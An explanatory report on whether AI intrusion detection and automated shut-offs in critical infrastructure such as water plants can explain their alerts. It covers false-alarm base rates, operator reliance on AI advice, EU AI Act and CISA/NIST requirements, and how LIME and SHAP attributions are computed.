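# Explainability requirements for AI-driven cybersecurity automation in critical infrastructure, and the evidence on operator trust

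## How AI defends critical infrastructure and why explanations are asked for

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. The organisations that run them use machine learning to detect intruders in their computers and control equipment and, increasingly, to respond to them. Many of the models are opaque. For example, a neural network may flag a stream of sensor readings as suspicious without a reason that a person could check. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that make a model's decisions or workings understandable to people. Regulators and researchers ask for these methods in critical infrastructure because someone often has to decide, based on an alert, whether to disrupt a process that a city depends on.

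Research has been slow to respond to requests for explanations. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI for security teams, published between 2017 and 2023. About 65% dealt with detection, and 88% gave no information on explainability.

### What a water plant has to protect

In a plant where a pump fills a storage tank, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with the target level, called the set point, and starts or stops the pump. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a typical installation as many such loops, with cycle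 times from milliseconds to minutes. Operators follow the process on a screen, where they can also change set points. If the tanks and pumping stations are far apart, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system polls each site every few seconds or minutes and brings the readings to one control room.

Operational technology (OT) is any hardware or software that monitors or controls physical processes, including a building's door locks and ventilation. An industrial control system (ICS), a main kind of OT, consists of the sensors, actuators (pumps, valves, breakers), controllers and software that run an industrial process.

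An intruder on the plant's network could raise the set point or switch off the high-level alarm. A more careful intruder would falsify the level reading, so that the pump keeps filling a full tank while the operator's screen looks normal. NIST lists both kinds of interference among the incidents that OT owners should expect. The falsified reading also matters for explainability, because an explanation of an alert usually points to sensor values, which the attacker may have falsified.

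Defenders of office IT worry first about the confidentiality and integrity of data, and they can usually reboot a machine or take it offline for an hour. In operational technology (OT), human safety comes first, then the process itself, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. Owners must often plan an outage days or weeks ahead. OT components also typically last 10 to 15 years, and some systems more than 20, compared with three to five years for office computers. Many run software that its makers no longer support, and some have too little memory to run security software or keep error logs. Defenders therefore often have to monitor such devices from outside, through their network traffic and the behaviour of the process.

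Isolation once gave OT some protection, but OT now shares networks, operating systems and remote access with ordinary IT. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack in December 2025 on Polish energy systems, including the software that manages renewable generation. Lee heads Dragos, a company that sells OT security, and so has an interest in raising the alarm, but also makes the specific complaint that too many operators cannot work out what happened, when or why after an incident.

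### The path of an alert

An intrusion detection system (IDS) watches network traffic, computers or process data and raises an alert when it finds signs of a possible attack. Some detectors match activity against rules that describe known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it. This approach suits industrial plants, where the same processes repeat for years and few attacks have been recorded.

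Suppose a water plant's pump has run for twenty minutes and the reported tank level has not changed. A model trained on months of ordinary operation has learned that the level normally changes when the pump runs, so it raises an alert. A network detector might have caught the intruder responsible earlier, when an unfamiliar laptop sent a command to the controller.

The alert then usually goes to a platform that collects and correlates alerts from many tools, and from there to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of labour in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, deciding whether each is a real attack, a false alarm or a case to escalate. Tier 2 analysts investigate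 the escalated cases, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders and do forensic work.

To investigate the stuck water level, the Tier 1 analyst might check for other alerts about the same controller and for scheduled maintenance, then call the control room, where an operator can send someone to look at the tank. A jammed sensor, a technician at work and an attack can all produce the same flat line. It may take both people to tell them apart, since the analyst understands the network and the operator understands the water system. If they conclude it is an attack, they can block the laptop's connection, cut off a compromised workstation or run the pump by hand. Each step has its own risks. Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake disrupts one employee's work, while disconnecting the wrong controller could interrupt the water supply.

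### Advice, approval and action without a human

AI can be used at several points along this path, with different levels of authority. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of autonomy, from fully manual work to fully autonomous operation. The need for explanation depends on whether a person takes an action, approves it or only finds out about it.

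A system that only advises ranks a water-level alert as urgent and may suggest a cause. Its explanation is evidence for a decision the analyst still has to make. A system that acts after approval might prepare to block a laptop and wait for the analyst to approve the block. The explanation is then the main basis for approval, but a busy analyst who has approved two hundred correct blocks may not read the next explanation. A system that acts alone blocks the laptop immediately and explains afterward, so its explanation can help people reverse a mistake or learn from it, but not prevent it.

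Security teams already automate responses where mistakes do little harm. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has handled some of its network alerts automatically since 2020, for instance by blocking the internet addresses involved. Speed matters because an intruder can move faster than a Tier 1 analyst can read. In a plant, however, a fast response to a false alert works against the defender, which is why CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

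### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are false depends on more than the quality of the detector. For example, a system might examine one million events a day, ten of which belong to attacks. It might detect 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless events.

| | Events | Share that triggers an alert | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 99% | about 10 |
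| Harmless events | 999,990 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

The analyst receives about 1,010 alerts, and roughly one in a hundred is real. The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alert; then

P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I)].

With the numbers above, 0.98% of alerts are real. A perfect detection rate would raise this share only to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth, 0.01%, would raise it to 9%, and for half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Most alerts are false because attacks are so rare. Judging a detector by its 99% detection rate alone ignores this low base rate, an error statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

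Axelsson (1999) first made this argument for intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper uses the example of a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, twenty of them left by intruders. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 2% of the alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care at that point when an alarm went off.

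Field data have since confirmed the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at the Illinois centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. The centre is an open research network and sees far more hostile traffic than a water plant should, so its alert volume will not apply there. Volumes also differ widely between offices. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites reports ranging from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, with no standard benchmark.

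The remaining alerts at the Illinois centre were not all mistakes by the detector. At least 27% recorded attacks that had failed. Another 49% were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the alert correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate reason. This complicates the case for explanations, because even with a faithful account of why a benign trigger fired, the analyst would still need to know something about the organisation to dismiss it, such as who was working on which machine that morning.

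Reviewing so many false alarms also changes how people work. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), university volunteers played junior analysts and judged alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. (The paper calls this share of alarms the "false alarm rate", whereas the example above used the share of harmless events.) Both groups caught a similar proportion of the real attacks, with medians around 85%. But in the group with more false alarms, only 33% of the median participant's escalations were correct, compared with 80% in the other group, and the task took 40% longer. One participant described escalating more than seemed warranted to avoid missing a threat. The volunteers were not professionals and worked for less than an hour. Even in the harder condition, one alarm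 in seven was real, which is less demanding than one in a hundred. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts under a sustained load resort to skimming by severity score and to rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, both of which leave gaps for an attacker to use.

### What an explanation is for

People ask for explanations in this setting for at least four different purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

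The need for an explanation is most pressing when an analyst is judging an alert. A Tier 1 analyst has perhaps a minute to decide whether the alert is a real threat or one of the many false alarms. A score for each of fifty sensor readings probably does not help, but an explanation such as "Pump running, level unchanged for twenty minutes" does, because the analyst can check it against something outside the model.

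Once operators believe an alert, they need to find its cause so they know which device to isolate or repair. Disturbances spread through a physical process, so if an intruder closes a valve, the pressure may look abnormal elsewhere before anyone notices the valve. An explanation can therefore correctly identify the reading that triggered the alert and still lead the repair crew to the wrong place.

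Auditing happens later and serves managers, regulators and investigators, who want to reconstruct why the system acted as it did and judge whether it behaves acceptably in general. They have time, and they need complete records more than brevity. CISA lists difficulty in correcting errors and auditing systems among the risks of AI that nobody can explain.

Developers want explanations so that they can improve the model. An explanation might show that a detector for the water plant relies on the hour of the day, because every attack in its training data happened in the afternoon. Developers could use that finding even if no operator ever saw it. For this purpose, the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually used. An analyst in a hurry could occasionally be helped by a plausible explanation that happened to be right, even if it was not faithful.

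### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Advocates of explainable security tools often promise that explanations will increase trust. Giarimpampa and colleagues, for example, expect explainable methods to make SOC staff trust and accept AI tools more. Whether more trust would be an improvement depends on how good the tools are and on whether people act on the trust they feel.

Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a system. Psychologists often define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses this definition to distinguish trust from reliance, which is acting on the advice. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching behaviour. An overworked analyst, for example, may rely on a tool they distrust because they have no time to do anything else. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with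 Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), which accounts for about 18% of the variation. People who used the AI's explanations also reported more reliance on it, while people who went to the underlying evidence reported less. This correlation could run in either direction, but it is a reason not to treat a high trust score as a sign of careful checking.

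Appropriate reliance means avoiding both over-reliance, which is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Raising trust may well reduce under-reliance, but it also increases over-reliance if it makes people more willing to follow every recommendation. In a plant, one wrongly accepted recommendation can do more harm than many correct ones do good.

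A single accuracy figure does not show this. In the base-rate example, an analyst who dismisses every alert unread is right 99% of the time but misses every attack. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that avoid this problem, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces them. To measure these ratios, people first judge a case alone, then see the AI's advice and decide again.

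- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose an assistant classifies 100 alerts and gets 90 right. The analyst's first judgement was wrong on 20 alerts that the assistant got right, and right on 8 that the assistant got wrong. Both were right on 70 and wrong on 2. An analyst who always adopts the assistant's verdict accepts all 20 corrections and resists none of the 8 errors, which gives 90 correct decisions, a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. A colleague with the same first judgements who accepts 15 of the corrections and resists 6 of the errors gets 91 right and scores 75% on both ratios. Their accuracy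 is almost the same, but only the colleague is overseeing the assistant. These ratios are hard to compute outside the laboratory, because a working analyst normally sees the AI's verdict together with the alert and never records a first judgement. There is no settled alternative either. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), research on the validity of the competing measures remains limited.

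Reporting appropriate reliance as a single number can cause the same masking. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations had not made people better at telling good advice from bad. Explanations can also do harm, because people tend to believe fluent, plausible text without examining it. Earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that explanations supporting the AI's answer caused over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* hypothesizes that such explanations help when trust is low, by keeping people from rejecting good advice.

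The main question is whether explanations help people catch the system's errors. Testing this requires cases that researchers know the system got wrong, and a comparison of what people do with and without the explanation. Ratings of how clear or reassuring an explanation seemed cannot replace that comparison. Explanations attached to alerts can also do little about attacks the system misses, because the analyst receives no alert to explain. Of 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert records, 4 were undetectable from the network alerts.

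## What laws and official guidance require

Most official calls for explainable security tools are advisory. The main exception is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which from December 2027 will require some AI systems in critical infrastructure to produce output that their users can interpret. This requirement will probably apply to an AI system that stops a pump to prevent an accident, but probably not to an ordinary intrusion detector, because the law treats tools used solely for cybersecurity separately. Many products combine safety and cybersecurity functions, and whether the requirement applies to them is unsettled.

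### Explainability, transparency, logging and oversight

Officials give these four terms different meanings, and a product can have one of the qualities they describe without the others. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies define explainability as making the reasoning behind an individual AI decision understandable to users. They use transparency to mean openness about how the whole system works and how its makers developed it.

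Suppose the water plant's detector blocks a laptop. An explanation might be that the laptop had never before sent a command to the pump controller. Transparency would come from the vendor's documentation, which might state that the model was trained on three months of summer traffic. A log would record the detector's input, its score and the time of the block. Human oversight would mean that someone on shift has the authority and the means to restore the connection. With a good log, an investigator can establish what happened even if nobody knows why the model gave the laptop that score. The person on shift can also lift the block without an explanation, but would have little information for deciding whether to do so.

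NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind, links transparency to what happened, explainability to how the system reached its decision, and interpretability to what the output means for the person using it. European law uses "transparent" more broadly, for a system whose output people can interpret. A vendor that promises transparency may therefore be offering anything from a manual to a reason for each alert.

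### The joint guidance for operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries published principles for AI in operational technology (OT) in December 2025. The document imposes no requirements, and its disclaimer describes all actions under it as voluntary.

CISA and its partners list lack of explainability in their table of AI risks, alongside poor data and models that lose accuracy over time. They expect it to lengthen a plant's recovery, create risks to functional safety, reduce availability and make troubleshooting harder. Recovery could take longer, for example, if an AI system stops a pump without giving a reason, because engineers may have to check for a sensor fault, a model error and an intruder's command before they can safely restart it.

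Regulators may require a robust record of AI decisions. Opaque models are difficult to audit, and the agencies address this mainly through logging, which can be as thorough for an opaque model as for a readable one. They advise operators to record the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of human users and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a changed set point may be unable to tell whether the model or a person changed it.

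The agencies are more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend points at which a human must intervene, based on safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the state of the process. For example, a plant might let the model vary a pump's speed within a fixed range but require human approval to start a second pump. The agencies also recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. These checks help most when an intruder has falsified the reading behind both an alert and its explanation.

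If the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA and its partners advise operators to set performance and safety thresholds for switching, and to include in their incident plans ways to bypass or replace the AI. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills needed for the fallback. They think large language models, which can invent plausible but false information, should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

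The advice on explainability is much less specific. The agencies advise operators to request clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions and, where possible, to explore interpretable models. They call understanding these decisions critical for safety and compliance, but concede that it is "an open question" whether XAI techniques are adequate for OT. They note that these tools are meant to help developers understand a model. Developers have more time than an operator facing an alarm, and different knowledge. The admission is somewhat more credible because Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell AI-based monitoring, contributed to the guidance.

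NIST's framework, which the agencies recommend, also sets no standard for a good enough explanation, although one of its intended outcomes is that an organisation explains, validates and documents its model and interprets the output in context. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Such profiles are also voluntary, so they can help a utility organise its questions to a vendor but give it no legal right to the answers.

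### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In critical infrastructure, the deployer is usually the utility.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could create risks. "Where applicable", these instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This qualification seems to leave room for a system that has no such capacity. Article 13 also does not prescribe a method of explanation. A shut-off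 that displays the pressure reading and the limit it crossed might well comply, while a chart of scores for fifty sensors might not if the operators could not interpret it.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, although switching off the AI may remove the protection it provides. The design must help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the terms used earlier, Article 14 aims at appropriate reliance more than at trust, but it does not set a minimum for how often overseers must catch the system's errors.

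Other articles add duties that do not depend on explaining individual decisions. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

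Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. It expressly excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. If an AI system wrongly shuts off a household's water, the household therefore cannot use Article 86 to find out why, although the operator still needs to be able to interpret the system.

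### An intrusion detector, a shut-off and a combined product

Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, help courts interpret the law but cannot override the articles.

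The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this distinction to examples, including a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks, detects anomalous traffic and alerts security staff. The Commission classifies this system as not high-risk, noting that it operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. Most network intrusion detectors fit this description, so Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to them, even if their alerts are opaque.

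The Commission lists an AI system that triggers a safe stop in a dangerous condition as an example of a safety component. Requiring a person to approve each stop would not change that classification because, in the Commission's view, human involvement does not alter a system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its briefing for operators, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, expects this exemption to matter little here because a system that directly protects a plant does more than preparatory work.

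The European Commission would, however, apply the category only where a member state has designated the user as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. The duties would not apply to the same shut-off in a smaller, undesignated waterworks. Assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A mechanical float switch that stops the pump when the tank is full might therefore help take the AI system out of the high-risk class.

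If a vendor combines the detector with the shut-off, the Commission would generally assess the product as a whole. The draft treats AI components with a joint high-risk purpose as one system, so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting up their designs, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. Both the shutdown and the alerts that lead to it would then have to be interpretable. A module that is truly separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose is excluded. A vendor could therefore sell the network detector with an optional shut-off and keep the detector exempt at plants that never connect the two.

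The Commission is less consistent about anomaly detectors that monitor the physical process. It classifies a system as high-risk if it finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown. But it exempts a system that finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, reasoning that this merely enriches the operator's decision. That exemption is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that human involvement makes no difference. The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, yet includes camera and drone systems that protect a site's perimeter, presumably from third parties.

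For the stuck water level, whether the detector is a safety component may depend on how the vendor describes it. It could be one if it is sold as protection against overflow, but it probably is not if the same model and screen are sold as a way to find intruders. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, reinforces this by defining a safety function by the provider's intended purpose. Vendors who want to avoid the duties therefore have a reason to call their products cybersecurity tools.

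That label may not always protect them. The amended definition also includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. A tool that disconnects a controller whenever it suspects an intrusion has a cybersecurity purpose, but a false alarm could leave a pump running without control. The definition's wording suggests that such a tool is high-risk. Recital 55 suggests that it is not, and the Commission's list of protective functions seems to leave the tool out. The duties do not apply yet, so no court has had to decide. Another part of the package, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), says the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide,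 the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

Under Article 25, a utility also takes on a provider's obligations if it changes the intended purpose of a system it deploys and the change makes the system high-risk. This could happen if an engineer connects a security detector's alarm to a pump's emergency stop. The Digital Omnibus then requires the original vendor to disclose documentation, known limitations and failure modes, unless the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Vendors can easily add such a clause to a contract, and a utility that overlooks it could have to account for a model it cannot inspect.

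### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86. Without the standards, providers still lack an agreed way to show that a system is transparent enough.

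Systems already on the market before that date are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit before December 2027 can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter for municipal waterworks. Elsewhere, because OT equipment lasts so long, a shut-off installed in 2027 could still be running in the late 2030s without having to meet Article 13. For detectors that learn, it may be disputed whether retraining on new data is a significant design change.

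The Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to a shut-off sold as a safety component of a machine, because the Omnibus moved machinery out of the group of products they cover directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Duties to investigate and report

An intrusion detector that falls outside the AI Act is still subject to cybersecurity law. The EU's NIS2 Directive (2022), which member states implement through national law, covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and water. It does not require AI to be explainable, but it does require these organisations to manage cyber risks and handle incidents, and it makes their management responsible for approving and overseeing the measures they take.

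NIS2 requires an organisation to explain a serious incident. The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, stating where applicable whether it suspects a malicious act, and a fuller notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours. A final report, normally due a month later, must describe the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. An alert that gives only an anomaly score of 0.97 does not help much with any of these reports. But the organisation may meet the requirements using network records and forensic work, without learning why the model raised the alert.

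Grid operators in North America have a comparable duty under CIP-015-1, a reliability standard that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved in 2025. It requires operators of the more important control systems to detect anomalous activity inside their protected networks and evaluate it to decide what to do next. The operator must do this evaluation whether the alert came from a neural network or a simple rule. A good explanation of the alert could speed up the evaluation. The operator would also need records of the evaluation for an audit.

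### Explanations or proven limits

CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features of their products and let customers disable them. A national grid company may manage this, but a small waterworks that buys a finished product probably lacks the bargaining power. A firm legal requirement would give the small buyer the same information. It would also make human approval more meaningful, because the approver relies mainly on the explanation. Research gives some support for a requirement too, since so few papers on security AI address explainability that voluntary interest has evidently not been enough to make it routine.

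The main objection to requiring explanations is that the agencies themselves consider the value of explanations in OT unproven. Vendors could comply by attaching a chart to every alert, and the chart may point to the wrong sensor or make a wrong verdict more convincing. Some protective actions also have to happen faster than anyone can read an explanation. Engineers accept a conventional pressure relief valve because they have tested it and know how it fails, and on this view they should judge an AI shut-off the same way. A regulator could inspect test results, measure false alarms and watch staff practise the return to manual control, which are all easier to verify than whether an explanation accurately reflects how the AI reached its verdict.

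Testing is limited because few attacks on industrial plants have been recorded and the next intruder may do something new. A threshold for switching back to conventional control works only if someone notices that the AI's performance has fallen. Not every plant has a safe state to fall back on. Stopping a pump prevents an overflow but may leave a hospital without water. In such cases, a person has to weigh the dangers and needs to know what the system has detected.

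Whether testing or explanation should take priority depends on what the system may do. A shut-off that acts within milliseconds should first have tests, hard limits and a fallback, along with records that let engineers investigate afterwards. For a system that waits for approval, an understandable reason is part of the safeguard, and regulators should require evidence that it helps operators refuse wrong proposals. The AI Act already combines the two approaches for high-risk systems, which must be tested, robust and interpretable. Its weakness is that security tools can fall outside its scope and still influence the same decisions.

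### Who must be able to understand what

| Who | What they must be able to understand or do | Source | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator overseeing a high-risk AI shut-off | Interpret its output, know its limits, override or stop it | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, from 2 December 2027; most unchanged older systems are exempt |
| Utility using such a shut-off | Keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it | AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, with the same dates and exemption |
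| Analyst using a detector solely for cybersecurity | Understand the reasons for an alert | CISA | No |
| OT staff working with AI | Check its output against other evidence and return to non-AI control | CISA | No |
| Organisation reporting a serious incident in the EU | Identify the probable threat or root cause | NIS2, Article 23 | Yes, through national law |
| Operator of important North American grid systems | Evaluate anomalous network activity and decide on further action | CIP-015-1 | Yes, phased in |
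| Organisation developing or using AI | Explain and document the model, and interpret its output in context | NIST's AI framework | No |
| Person affected by a decision based on infrastructure AI | No right to an explanation | AI Act, Article 86 | Excepted |

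## How explanations of an alert are computed and classified

The AI Act leaves the method of explanation to the provider, and the available methods give different information about an alert. One shows the rule that triggered the alert, another estimates how much each reading added to its score, and another finds a change that would have prevented it. Developers have also begun to add language models that describe this evidence in sentences.

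### Five ways to sort explanations

An intrinsic explanation is the readable model itself, such as a short list of rules, so an operator can see the rule that fired, which is the reason for the alert. When the model is opaque, a second calculation produces a post-hoc explanation, which is an estimate of the reason and may be wrong. Even a simple type of model can be unreadable. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, point to work that replaced the names of features with integers, so a rule might read "feature 17 above 0.4", which is no use to an analyst.

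A local explanation covers one decision, and a global one covers the model's overall behaviour. The analyst triaging the stuck water level needs a local explanation. A developer who suspects that the detector relies on the hour of the day needs a global one, because a single alert might not reveal this reliance.

Methods also differ in the access they need. Model-agnostic methods only send inputs to a model and record the outputs, so they work with any detector. Model-specific methods use the model's internals, such as the branches of a tree or the connections in a neural network, which a waterworks that has bought a finished product usually cannot see. The waterworks may not be able to use a model-agnostic method either, because it can need thousands of queries to the detector and the vendor may not allow them.

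Nadeem and colleagues list fourteen classes of explanation method, with outputs such as feature scores, rules, heat maps and similar past cases. They warn that a picture of a model does not necessarily explain it. One malware tool let analysts trace individual paths through a model made of about 100 decision trees, but this did not make it easier to understand what the model was doing.

Finally, explanations differ by intended reader. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* (2026), a review of 40 studies on industrial systems, matches explanations to the time readers have. An operator who must decide within seconds or minutes needs the few features that contributed most to the alert and a confidence level. A control engineer who has minutes or hours can use a longer causal account and test what would have happened under other settings. An analyst writing a report may want a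 full narrative and comparable cases.

### Rules and decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions that an algorithm has learned from data. For the stuck water level, the tree might check whether the pump has run for more than fifteen minutes, then whether the level has risen by less than a centimetre, and then whether the outlet valve is closed. If all three answers are yes, it raises an alert. The path through the questions is the local explanation, and the whole tree is the global one. The explanation always matches the model because it doesn't require a second calculation.

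*Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for Industry 5.0 and Adversarial XAI* (2025), a review of 135 studies, notes that deep decision trees are harder to read than shallow ones and tend to fit noise in the training data, and that fixed rules cope poorly with attacks that change.

Researchers disagree about whether a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, is interpretable. Nadeem and colleagues class it as opaque, while the Industry 5.0 review lists it among the interpretable models. The same review says that combining the trees obscures individual decisions, and it later includes ensembles among the models that need post-hoc methods. The forest is opaque to an operator, who cannot read a hundred decision paths while responding to an alarm.

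Developers can also train a small decision tree to imitate an opaque detector. They run the detector on many records and train the tree to predict its outputs. People can then read this surrogate model in place of the original. But a surrogate that agrees with the detector on 95% of records may still disagree with it on the alert being explained. Even when the two give the same output, they may reach it in different ways.

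### LIME

LIME and SHAP are the two most common post-hoc methods in intrusion detection. Both produce attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to the model's output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A detector may be complicated overall and still behave simply around a single case. LIME uses this in five steps:

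1. Start from the input that raised the alert and create many slightly altered copies.
2. Run the detector on each copy and record its score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model, with only a few features, to these scores.
5. Report the features with the largest coefficients.

For an alert about commands to a pump controller, the explanation might be that the score rises steeply with the number of commands and hardly depends on their size. The analyst gets a short list of features and does not need to know the detector's design.

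The ranked list of features depends on choices that the analyst never sees. The altered copies of the alert are random, so two runs can rank the features differently, and someone has to decide how much a copy may differ from the original. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in the procedure and argues that users should not overlook them.

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) raise two further objections to LIME in *LEMNA*. If the boundary between "normal" and "attack" curves sharply near the alert, a straight line no longer describes the detector's behaviour for many of the copies. LIME also treats features as independent, so a copy may combine a running pump with a motor that draws no current. Guo and colleagues argue that such errors matter more in security than in image recognition, because one wrongly highlighted byte can mislead someone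 analysing a program, while an orange is still recognisable with a few wrongly highlighted pixels.

### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the proceeds of joint work among the players. SHAP treats the features as players and divides the change in the model's score among them.

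Write N for the set of all features and v(S) for the average score when the calculation fixes only the features in the group S. The contribution of feature i is then

φ(i) = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |N|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the probability that exactly this group of features comes before i when the features are added in random order, and the second is the amount that i adds to the group. A feature's contribution is therefore the average amount it adds over all orders.

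Suppose a detector at the water plant uses two features. Feature A is the presence of unusual write commands, which change a value in the controller, such as the set point. Feature B is a source address that has never contacted the controller before. The alert score is 0.05 with neither feature, 0.35 with A alone, 0.15 with B alone and 0.85 with both. The features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

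| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The contributions sum to 0.80, the rise from 0.05 to 0.85. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the defining property of additive attributions is that they account for the difference between the model's output and a reference value.

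A alone raises the score by 0.30 and B alone raises it by 0.10. The other 0.40, half of the total, appears only when the two occur together. The formula splits it equally between them, so a bar chart would show 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B but not the effect of the combination, which an analyst would probably want to know. A linear fit of the kind LIME uses loses the same information. With equal weight on the four cases, it gives the same two values as coefficients but misses each of the four scores by 0.10.

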